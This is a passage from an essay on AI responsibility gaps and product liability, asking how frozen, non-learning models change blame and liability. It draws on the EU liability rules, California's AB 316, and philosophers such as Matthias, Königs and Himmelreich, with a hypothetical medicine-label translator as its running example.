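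Izquierdo Grau argues that continuous learning should count as a reason for finding a product defective only when the product is generative AI, by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. He describes systems that don't learn after deployment as "entirely predictable", and in his conclusions he compares non-generative AI to software programmed in advance.

Izquierdo Grau's definition mixes up several properties. A generative model produces things like text or images, and the weights of most commercial language models stay fixed while people use them. The elevator in Matthias's example learns in use without generating anything. If courts followed the definition literally, Article 7(2)(c) would cover many chatbots that don't learn in use but not the elevator.

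We could replace "generative" with "learning in use", which seems closer to what Izquierdo Grau wants, but the claim about predictability would still be wrong. The models in the insecure-code experiments had finished training and still surprised the researchers. Izquierdo Grau also notes that unexpected behaviour can come from a fault in how a product processes its training models or input data, so such behaviour doesn't require continuous learning.

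His mistake could even hurt the manufacturers of frozen products. If the behaviour of these products were entirely predictable, every defect in them would be discoverable, and their manufacturers could never use the development risk defence. However, his main practical conclusion doesn't depend on the mistake. He wants to hold manufacturers liable for what their products learn because they can still correct the products, and this reason applies to any product they can update.

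The AI Act handles the distinction better. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a frozen model that meets the rest of the definition counts as an AI system even though it does not learn after sale.

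### California's AB 316

California has a much narrower rule. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI doesn't mention adaptiveness, so the rule is the same for a system that learns in use and one that doesn't.

But AB 316 expressly lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and it doesn't make anyone liable without fault. In a California negligence claim, the shower company couldn't blame the controller's own decision, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have foreseen the scalding. In the EU, that argument would help the company only if no one had the knowledge needed to discover the defect.

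### Compensation without blame

Strict liability settles who pays in many cases where Matthias would say that nobody is responsible. The European Union justifies it in Recital 2 as a way to share the risks of modern production fairly, a reason that applies even when the company has done nothing wrong. A company that profits from selling thousands of controllers can insure itself and include the cost in the price, while the person it injures usually can't.

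A judgment against the shower company would therefore leave open who, if anyone, was to blame. An engineer may have skipped the 256 simple tests to save an afternoon, a manager may have removed the temperature limit because customers had complained about lukewarm showers, or everyone may have been careful. The customer gets the same compensation in each case, and the court doesn't have to find out which is true, although the documents the company discloses may reveal it.

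A person can also be to blame for a loss that the directive doesn't cover. For example, a careless elevator designer may be to blame for the executive's financial loss.

Injured people can still bring fault-based claims under national law, where what a company could have foreseen often matters. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make such claims about AI easier to prove, but later withdrew the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

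## What changes in the responsibility gap when models are frozen

A frozen model can be as hard to predict in a particular case as one that goes on learning. Suppose a company sells pharmacies a model that translates medicine labels from English into Spanish, and its weights never change after sale. It usually translates well, but on labels in capital letters it sometimes leaves the word "once" untranslated. In Spanish, "once" means eleven, so a patient who should take one tablet a day takes eleven and ends up in hospital.

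Nobody at the company could have found this fault by inspecting the weights or identified the patient beforehand. If that excuses the maker of a learning machine, it seems to excuse this company too. But the company sold the exact model that made the mistake, and it could have entered the same label before any patient saw it.

### The decision to release

Makers of learning machines also decide to release them, but those machines keep changing after release. An elevator that strands an executive in May has changed since its maker tested it in January. The label translator's model is frozen, so the company can't blame later changes to the model. Whether anyone is at fault depends mostly on what people at the company knew, or should have known, when they released the translator.

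Philosophers call ignorance culpable if it is the person's own fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light because she didn't know the rule. She is still responsible, since drivers have a duty to know the rule. A company that tested its model only on ordinary sentences has no better excuse if pharmacies often print labels in capitals.

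Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and cannot predict with any precision what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is clearly to blame, and that a responsibility gap can plausibly arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Some philosophers deny that negligence alone deserves blame, because a negligent person doesn't have the harm in mind. Königs points out that if they are right, the engineer's excuse has nothing to do with her machine's autonomy.

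A person can also be blamed for a harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. In another example from the Cambridge chapter, someone with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but we can trace the injury back to his decision to drive, when he knew about the risk and could have stayed at home. Philosophers call this tracing, and some of its defenders call the earlier choice a "benighting action".

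Releasing a model looks a lot like deciding to drive, because the company knows it can't predict everything the model will do and sells it anyway. The Cambridge chapter comes close to saying that this is enough to make the company responsible, since people who knowingly take a risk accept responsibility for it.

However, our judgment of the driver depends on the size of the risk. If he has one seizure a month, at random times, the chance of one during a half-hour drive is about 1 in 1,440. Over 500 such drives, he has a 29% chance of at least one seizure at the wheel. Someone whose last seizure was ten years ago also knows that another is possible. Yet many countries let him drive, and few people would blame him if he had one at the wheel. Both drivers know they can't predict their next seizure, so that knowledge alone isn't enough for blame.

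It does give a maker reasons to act, though. She can test more, restrict how people use the model, add a safeguard or delay the release. The label company could have added a fixed rule that stops any Spanish label containing "once" unless the English label says "eleven". Asking a bilingual pharmacist which mistakes would be dangerous would have been enough to think of this rule, even if the company didn't know about the problem with capitals.

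This is harder for a general-purpose chatbot because nobody can list the dangerous mistakes it could make. The Cambridge chapter concedes that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

Some philosophers would fill this gap by having people accept responsibility in advance. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, mentions an earlier proposal of this kind, written with Tonkens. In the debate about autonomous weapons, a version of the idea is called the "moral gambit". People who build or deploy an unpredictable machine hope that nothing will go wrong, but agree beforehand to take the blame if it does. Freezing the model makes such an agreement better informed, because the label company has a finished model and a test report when it agrees, whereas the maker of a learning machine would be accepting blame for behaviour that doesn't exist yet.

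But if acceptance has to be voluntary, a company could refuse it and release the model anyway, unless somebody made acceptance a condition of release. Accepting blame also doesn't make a person blameworthy. A manager who takes the blame for a colleague's honest mistake may be admirable, but she hasn't done anything wrong. And the patient who takes the eleven tablets never agreed to the gamble.

### How hard the maker looked

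How much a maker can foresee depends partly on how thoroughly she investigates. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that we shouldn't expect ordinary people to foresee what AI systems will do. The systems' makers could find out a good deal by testing them, but currently have little incentive to do so. If the law excused makers for every harm they failed to foresee, those who investigated least would be excused most often.

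Rane mentions an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves very well. Researchers discovered that it was recognising snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures it had learned from. A maker who checked only its accuracy on similar pictures would have been satisfied, but she would probably have found the problem within minutes if she had tried a few pictures of wolves on grass.

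Rane proposes judging makers by what they did to find out how their models behave. Courts would start from presumptions, such as that AI should not be used in decisions that could seriously harm people. Makers could rebut these by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour, showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its actual uses, and releasing the data and code so that others could check the results.

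Such evidence stays valid for longer when the model is frozen. Suppose the fault in the label translator affects one in 100 labels in capitals. A bilingual pharmacist who checked 1,000 of them, at a minute each, would almost certainly find it in about 17 hours. She wouldn't have to repeat the check while the same model stayed on the market. If the model updated itself every week, checking each new version would take her about 870 hours a year. Foreseeing faults therefore takes less work when the model is frozen, and the less work a test takes, the harder it is to excuse a maker who skipped it.

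Rane's approach reduces the gap without closing it. After the capitals, the pharmacist could check abbreviations, spelling mistakes, rare drug names and every combination of these. At some point another week of testing will no longer be worth the delay, particularly if patients are struggling with English labels in the meantime. The company still has a good excuse for any fault that only testing beyond that point would have revealed.

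### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that people can control a risk without controlling the particular harm. His example is a commander who sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would happen in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she didn't. The commander didn't control the bombing of these soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have attacked someone else or nobody. But she did control whether there was a drone in the region that might bomb someone.

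Himmelreich compares the commander, who may have had good intentions, to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but he is surely responsible for the death. Similarly, the label company controls whether patients face the risk of a wrong label, though not which patient gets one. The elevator's maker also controls whether people face a risk, so on this view it makes little difference whether a machine learns before or after it is sold.

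The weak point in Himmelreich's argument is that the commander has to control very little. Himmelreich assigns her the outcome that the drone bombs some targets or none, which covers everything that could happen once the drone is in the air, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling the decision to send the drone.

Himmelreich also uses "responsible" to mean something milder than blameworthy. In one of his examples, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must answer for her decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right one. Matthias could accept this, because the gap he describes concerns blame, and Himmelreich leaves open when a commander deserves blame. But it would matter to the patient whether the company owed her an explanation.

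### Users who no longer teach the machine

Matthias thought that the programmer of a learning machine transfers part of her control over it to its environment. This is much less true of a frozen model. If the label translator learned from pharmacists' corrections, a lazy pharmacist who approved every label could teach it to leave more words in English, and the pharmacist might share the blame for later mistakes. A pharmacist using the frozen version may fail to catch a mistake, but can't make the model worse.

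Sparrow's comparison of programmers with the parents of grown-up children therefore gives the maker of a frozen model less of an excuse, because the model gains no experience after release. But freezing a model can also create a gap, because users no longer teach it. We can at least blame a hateful user who teaches a chatbot insults, but there may be nobody to blame if a careful company releases a frozen chatbot that produces the same insults unprompted.

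Users still choose the inputs, and the pharmacist who printed the label in capitals triggered the fault, though she didn't create it. Someone who switches on a light in a room with a gas leak may cause an explosion, but she is to blame only if she smelled the gas or should have. Similarly, the pharmacist is to blame if she had read a warning about capitals and ignored it. If the model is part of an agent that keeps notes, users can again shape what it does for months, so their share of the responsibility can grow.

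Freezing removes only some of the people who contribute to a machine's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, several public agencies and data from many other drivers. If the car's model is frozen, other drivers' data can't change it after the sale, though such data may have shaped it before. The companies and agencies are still involved.

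Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap from new AI systems reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency. If so, freezing a model would matter mainly because it leaves fewer people involved. But it is doubtful that the whole gap reduces to this. Königs deliberately gives his engineer sole charge of designing, building and operating her vehicle. Suppose she also tests it carefully, but it still injures someone in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. She may not be to blame, even though she is the only person involved.

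A case can also involve many hands without a responsibility gap. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An assistant boatman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had several weaknesses. Some of the people involved were clearly to blame, though it was hard to say how much blame each deserved.

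### The same fault in every copy

Suppose 2,000 pharmacies use the label translator. Together they print a million Spanish labels a year, 50,000 of them in capitals, and 500 of these tell patients to take eleven tablets. An average pharmacy prints one such label every four years, so its staff are unlikely to notice a pattern. The company could notice it quickly, because about ten patients a week get a wrong label. Even if only one in ten complains, it would receive about one complaint a week.

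This affects who should have known. A pharmacist who sees one strange label can reasonably take it for a printing error. As with the cancer detector and the unfamiliar ink, the company is excused only until it should have noticed the problem, and failing to collect complaints doesn't extend the excuse.

A useful warning is also easier to write for a frozen model, because the company can tell all 2,000 pharmacies to stop printing labels in capitals. The company can also correct the model for everyone at once, but the corrected model is a new release and may have new faults.

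However, shared faults make the total harm much harder to foresee. Suppose 2,000 pharmacies each have a learning copy with an independent 1% chance of picking up a dangerous habit. The number of pharmacies with a problem will probably be between 11 and 29. If the maker instead trains and freezes one model that has a 1% chance of containing the same fault, there is a 99% chance that no pharmacy has a problem and a 1% chance that all 2,000 do. The average is 20 pharmacies either way, but the maker of the frozen version has to prepare for an unlikely failure at every pharmacy at once.

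Checking a frozen model with a second copy doesn't help either, because the copies share even more mistakes than the separately trained networks that vote in the cancer detector. A careful maker would have a person or a different kind of program check the dangerous words.

### Drugs and ordinary programs

A critic could object that if unforeseeable behaviour without learning is enough for a responsibility gap, far too many things create one. A drug, for example, doesn't change after sale, but if it causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Yet hardly anyone thinks that drugs create a responsibility gap.

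Large conventional programs, which involve no learning, raise the same problem. A program with 300 on/off settings has $2^{300}$ possible configurations, far too many to test.

A defender of the argument could reply that people can inspect code but not weights. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line, and whoever wrote that line could have discovered the fault by rereading it. A network has no such line, so its fault may not be traceable to any particular person's mistake, even if everyone involved kept perfect records.

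This reply is partly right. But reading a program line by line doesn't show how its parts will interact, and serious faults can survive for years in code that anyone can read. And weights are partly readable, since researchers have found features inside a model that gave early warning of bad behaviour. The difference between code and weights is therefore one of degree. The reply also doesn't answer the comparison with drugs. A chemist can know a molecule's exact structure without being able to predict its side effects from it, just as a maker can have all the weights without knowing what the model will do.

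Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap suggests a better reply. He requires that a machine with at least minimal agency does something nobody is responsible for, and that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Drugs lack even minimal agency, so they create no gaps. The label translator does a job that a person used to do, and a human translator who left "once" on a Spanish label would normally have been careless. The patient has lost somebody she could have blamed, which doesn't happen when she suffers a side effect.

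Königs objects that whether the human would have been responsible depends on how we imagine the case. A pathologist who carefully examines a misleading sample isn't to blame for getting it wrong, so perhaps a cancer detector that makes the same mistake doesn't create a gap. The definition also covers machines that have never learned anything, such as an automatic barrier that replaces a keeper at a railway crossing, so it distinguishes machines from drugs but not learning machines from ordinary automation.

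The other option is to accept that gaps are common, as Simpson and Müller's bridge example suggests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that gaps in culpability existed before AI, citing bureaucracies and corporations. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

If they are right, the comparison with drugs makes Matthias's conclusion less novel but doesn't refute it. He could still say that learning machines make such harms more common, since he wrote about "an increasing class of machine actions". But that is a claim about frequency, which examples like the elevator can't establish.

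### When nobody was careless

Even if some gaps remain, they may not matter much. A common worry is that makers will stop taking care if nobody can fairly blame them. Königs replies that gaps arise only where people have already taken care. We can still blame careless makers, make them pay and, where appropriate, punish them, so makers have the same reasons to be careful as before.

Königs also challenges believers in responsibility gaps to name conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes harm but would be blameworthy with a conventional machine. One possible answer is releasing a frozen model without fully understanding it. An engineer who ships a brake controller containing code she has never tried to understand is careless, because she could have studied it. The maker of a cancer detector doesn't fully understand her network either, but studying the weights might not help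 her much. If the network finds cancers that no readable program can find, it may be reasonable to release it after good tests. Königs could reply that it is careless to use a network where a readable program would do equally well. This seems right, so the answer applies only to tasks that need an opaque model.

Champagne thinks a responsibility gap can't be harmless, because it is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is bad by definition. But if we called the same cases "blameless machine harms", it would still be an open question whether they are worse than other harms for which nobody is to blame.

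Champagne also argues that makers, however well-meaning, cannot foresee and limit what a truly autonomous robot does. If the manufacturer had some input into a particular deed, he says, the robot wasn't truly autonomous. By this standard, the label translator isn't autonomous, since the weights the company chose to sell help determine every word. It is unclear, however, whether his argument applies to frozen models. Elsewhere he attributes robots' unpredictability to their being trained rather than directly programmed, which is also true of frozen models, but he quotes Matthias's definition, in which the machine's rules change during use, and that would exclude them.

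Champagne is more persuasive when he responds to an analogy by Huzeyfe Demirtas, in which a soldier takes all reasonable precautions before shooting an arrow into a war zone. The arrow kills someone, and Demirtas thinks the soldier isn't responsible. Champagne answers that an AI system can cause harm by working in an unexpected way, not only by malfunctioning. The wolf classifier fits this description, since it found a pattern in its pictures, as it was trained to do. But its makers wanted it to recognise wolves, so it is equally natural to say that it didn't work.

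Johnson thinks human choices, not the machine, determine whether there is a gap. A society can release a machine that nobody can control without accepting that nobody will answer for it. For example, it could require the label company to explain every serious mistranslation to a regulator and face consequences if the explanation was poor. The same requirement could apply if the model had learned its mistake the day before.

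Such arrangements can settle who has to explain and who has to act, but they can't by themselves make someone deserve blame, since an accusation can be unfair even when a regulator makes it. Clear duties, known in advance, do change what counts as carelessness. If the company ignores complaints it has a duty to investigate, it can't say that nobody told it to look. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

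Marino and Tamburrini concede that there may be a gap in moral responsibility, but deny that it prevents us from assigning liability. They point out that parents can be liable for damage their children cause, and that producers can be liable because they expect to profit. The liability of parents and pet owners is a better model for machines that learn after sale, because parents and pet owners can go on teaching and supervising, while producer liability is a better model for frozen machines.

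### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and freezing affects each of them differently.

| Gap | What is missing | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | Shrinks, and blame moves towards the release decision |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | Mostly remains |
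| Public accountability | Public agencies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Mostly remains |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to fulfil them | Moves towards the period before release |

The gap in moral accountability remains because frozen weights are just as opaque. A doctor who relies on a frozen detector may be unable to tell a patient why it reported cancer. But an investigator can repeat the same input, as with the frozen shower controller, and she can also vary it. If she enters the medicine label in lower case and the translation is correct, she has learned that the capitals caused the error, even if she doesn't know why.

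Public accountability depends more on institutions than on whether the model learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors in the United States who were unable or unwilling to explain errors in systems that allocate welfare benefits. A contractor can keep a frozen model secret as easily as one that learns. If a court orders an audit, freezing gives the auditor a fixed model to examine, but only if someone grants her access.

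Active responsibility covers the duties people have before anything goes wrong. Freezing concentrates many of these duties in the months before release, when the maker can still change the model. This could help, because one team can be in charge of the tests and know which model it is approving. It could also make people complacent after release. Three years after release, a pharmacy chain might buy new printers that print everything in capitals, and nobody would think to tell the maker, because the model hadn't changed.
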